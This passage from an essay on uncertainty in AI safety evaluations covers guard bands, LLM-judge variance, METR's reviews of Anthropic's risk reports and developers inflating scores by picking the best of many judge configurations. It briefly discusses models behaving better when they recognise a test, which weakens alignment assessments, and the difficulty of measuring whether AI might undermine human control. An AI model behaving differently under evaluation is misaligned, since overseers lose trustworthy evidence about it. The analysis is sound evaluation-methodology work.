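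An uncertainty budget does not change the decision when the margin is large. A chatbot that scores 1.40 has only about a 0.4% chance of exceeding 3.00, even with u = 0.61, the value calculated earlier from the widest plausible spread between judges. A chatbot that scores 6 fails under all three rules.

Many decisions have no numeric limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its claims about misalignment in words. It calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and supports this with arguments whose conclusions are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". The August report raised the rating for high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could plausibly still support very low.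 Putting a guard band between those two ratings would require attaching numbers to them.

The test may also fail to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them.

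If including such a doubt in the budget would let one unsupported number decide the outcome, the tester would do better to state the doubt in words and look for a way to measure it. Suppose a chatbot behaves better when it recognizes a test, which lowers its harm rating by somewhere between 0 and 1 point. The GUM's method would add 0.50 to the score and 0.29 to the list of standard uncertainties, giving 3.10 with u = 0.43, well above the limit. But the upper bound of 1 point was a guess, and a guess of 0.2 would have given 2.70.

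### METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk reports

A real dispute gives a better idea of how much an interval would help. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

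| Doubt in the October review | What an interval could have added |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk | Nothing, if placed around an audit score; a measured detection rate would need an interval of its own |
| Low risk depends on limited capabilities | Something, if capability scores are close to a level that would be dangerous |
| Monitoring looked weaker in examples withheld from the public | Nothing, because readers were missing evidence |
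| The report can't confidently rule out misalignment | Little, because this is a judgment about the whole argument |

The doubt about detection is the closest to being measurable. Researchers could train 25 models to misbehave in known ways and count how many an audit catches. If it caught 20, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 93%. This result would be far more informative about the audit's sensitivity than the sampling error of a mean score. It would not show whether accidental misalignment is harder to spot than planted misalignment.

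In March, METR (2026) raised a related concern about a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations, and an uncertainty budget for a judge's score has no row that covers it.

An interval would have been more useful in the part of the August report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, where the threshold was a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested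 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The same arithmetic applies here, although this is not a judge score. An estimate of 1.97 clears a one-sided 95% guard band below 2 only if its standard uncertainty is under 0.03/1.645, or 0.018. That is less than 1% of the estimate, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. With a more believable standard uncertainty of 0.2, the chance that the true value is over the threshold is 44%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce the 44% somewhat. Even so, stating the uncertainty would have made "not yet" hard to defend.

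Stating the uncertainty might not have changed the conclusion about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold, yet agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. An interval can show how imprecise an indicator is but can't settle what it means, and the evidence here was hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

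### Whether people act on stated uncertainty

No published experiment appears to have given AI developers or regulators the same score with and without an uncertainty interval and compared their decisions. The closest evidence is about whether unreported choices change conclusions and whether testers who act on an uncertainty budget get better measurements.

Messing cites a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues, who reran hypothesis tests on data labeled by language models. Changing the model, prompt or settings led to a wrong conclusion for 31% of the hypotheses.

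On the second, Messing used 50 responses about state institutions. Nine people had judged which country each response favored, and three language model judges did the same under 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature. Single combinations agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures, a choice based on the variance components, gave 80% agreement, which beat 73% of the single combinations. The gain is modest, and a tester who happened to pick one of the best combinations would have done better without averaging. The experiment also didn't test what readers do with a stated interval.

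Testing laboratories have far more experience using stated uncertainty in decisions. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* describes a steel specification of 16.0% to 18.0% nickel, measured with a standard uncertainty of 0.1%. A guard band for 95% confidence narrows the acceptable readings to between 16.2% and 17.8%. A batch that reads 16.1% then fails, although it would have passed without the guard band. The uncertainty changes the decision because the buyer and seller agreed in advance that it would. The example doesn't show how often laboratories adopt this rule.

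Such a rule has a drawback as well as a benefit. JCGM calculates the drawback for a factory where only 90% of resistors meet their specification and inspection uses guard bands of a quarter of U.

| Of 100 resistors | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Within specification | 83 | 7 |
| Out of specification | 1 | 9 |

Bad resistors fall from 10% of shipments to about 1%, but nearly half of the rejected resistors were good.

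Some laboratories deliberately leave uncertainty out of the decision. Electrical product testing laboratories commonly use accurate instruments, control temperature and humidity, and document their staff's competence, then treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible and apply the limit directly. Pinning a judge and fixing its prompt doesn't justify the same approach, because these controls keep the judge's error steady but don't make it small. Two fixed judges can still differ by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 10.

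The only controlled experiments on decisions come from risk communication. In a 2012 study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company who had to decide each night whether to pay for salting. Some saw only a forecast of the overnight low, while others also saw its uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty decided correctly more often, both when salting was needed and when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not help on its own, but advice combined with the uncertainty gave the best results. This suggests printing the interval for a judge's score next to the result of a decision rule.

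Numeric ranges do little harm to readers' trust, although developers often fear that an interval will make a result look weak. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with five experiments on nearly 6,000 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and most of the fall came from vague verbal statements.

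These results transfer to AI only in part. The salting game had known costs and a forecast whose uncertainty was correct, and players could learn from one night to the next. A release decision may happen a few times a year, its costs are disputed, and its outcome may not be visible for months. The participants also had no stake in the forecast, whereas a developer usually chooses the test, the judge and the limit, and loses money if the system fails the test. The laboratory rules are easier to borrow, since a regulator can impose them whatever the developer's motives. But a language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, unlike a steel batch, whose nickel content stays the same during inspection.

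### False precision, excuses and cost

One objection is that a budget replaces an honest "we don't know" with false precision. The worked example gives this some support, because two defensible calculations lead to opposite decisions. If three judges rate all 200 items and the mean stays at 2.60, u falls to 0.230. Under a normal distribution, the highest passing score is then 2.62, so the chatbot passes. Under a t-distribution with this design's ten degrees of freedom, the highest passing score is 2.58, so the chatbot fails.

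A tester in this position shouldn't treat the budget as settling the decision. Reporting 2.60 without its uncertainty wouldn't settle it either, because that implies the chatbot is clearly below the limit. A sensible rule would fix the choice of distribution in advance and require further testing whenever such a small change would reverse the decision.

Developers can also use an interval to excuse a bad result. They can call a chatbot's score of 3.20 ± 0.62 "consistent with" the limit of 3.00 because the interval includes 3.00. Under the same assumptions as before, however, the chance that the chatbot exceeds the limit is 74%. Reporting that chance next to the interval makes the excuse much harder to use, and guarded acceptance rules it out.

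Extra scoring costs little for short items. Messing's 50,760 safety verdicts cost about $12 in total, so judging 141 items with three judges and three wordings would cost around 30 cents. An audit of 4,100 long transcripts, at 50,000 tokens each, would cost about $1,000 per pass with a strong judge priced at $5 per million tokens, or about $9,000 for nine passes. That is minor for a company releasing a frontier model, but not for a university group. Human ratings are the main expense, especially where only a few experts can tell whether instructions would work.

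Delay is the more serious drawback, because guarded acceptance rejects some systems that meet the limit. Suppose a chatbot's true mean rating is exactly 2.60.

| Standard uncertainty | Highest passing score | Chance that the chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.312 (one judge, one wording) | 2.49 | 36% |
| 0.230 (three judges) | 2.62 | 54% |
| 0.142 (if items and runs were the only sources) | 2.77 | 88% |

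The developer can shorten the delay by reducing the measurement uncertainty. For example, if the tester rescored the calibration set on the day of the test and collected 115 human ratings instead of 64, u would fall to 0.18 and the corrected result of 2.70 would pass, though the new ratings might also change the score. A developer who draws up the budget first can see that about 50 more human ratings are worth buying.

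### Choosing the best of ten configurations

A developer whose system fails can also test it again with another judge or prompt. If the developer reports only the most favorable result, the score is biased, and an interval around it doesn't reveal that.

Messing simulated this with the variance components from the ideology ratings, which used a scale from 1 to 5. A developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best gained 0.26 points on average without any improvement in the system. The expected gain is

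E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where K is the number of attempts, each Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation that the choice of configuration causes. For ten attempts the first factor is about 1.54, so σ was about 0.17 points.

In the worked budget, wording and judge together have a standard deviation of √(0.12² + 0.25²), or 0.28 points. Picking the lowest of ten harm ratings would then lower the score by about 0.43 points, so a chatbot whose true mean is exactly at the limit of 3.00 would typically score 2.57. That score would pass with the guard band for items and repeated runs, which requires 2.77 or lower, but fail with the guard band for the full budget, which requires 2.49 or lower.

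Guard bands partly protect against repeated attempts, but the protection weakens as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a chatbot's true mean is 3.20 and each attempt uses new items, a new judge and a new wording, with u = 0.312.

| Rule | Chance of passing in one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 26% | 95% |
| Guarded acceptance at 2.49 | 1.1% | 11% |

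Averaging over more configurations shrinks the gain because it leaves less variation to exploit. In Messing's simulation, using eight prompt wordings instead of one cut the gain by 12%, while using three judges instead of one cut it by 30%. Using three judges with five wordings cut it by 46%. Adding judges had a larger effect because differences in how harshly they score overall accounted for 73% of the exploitable variance.

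There is evidence that companies choose among results in this way. Messing cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the highest score. By the formula above, 27 attempts inflate a score about 30% more than ten do, although the paper puts the increase at roughly 40%. Meta's case differs because it was choosing among models and people supplied the votes. Part of its gain may have come from picking a better model, whereas a developer who looks for a lenient judge gets a higher score only from noise.

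A developer can rule out the problem by fixing the judge, the wording and the number of attempts before the first run. If the developer has already made several attempts, the report should give all their scores. An outside tester could also rerun the chosen system once, on new items and with judges the developer has not tried.
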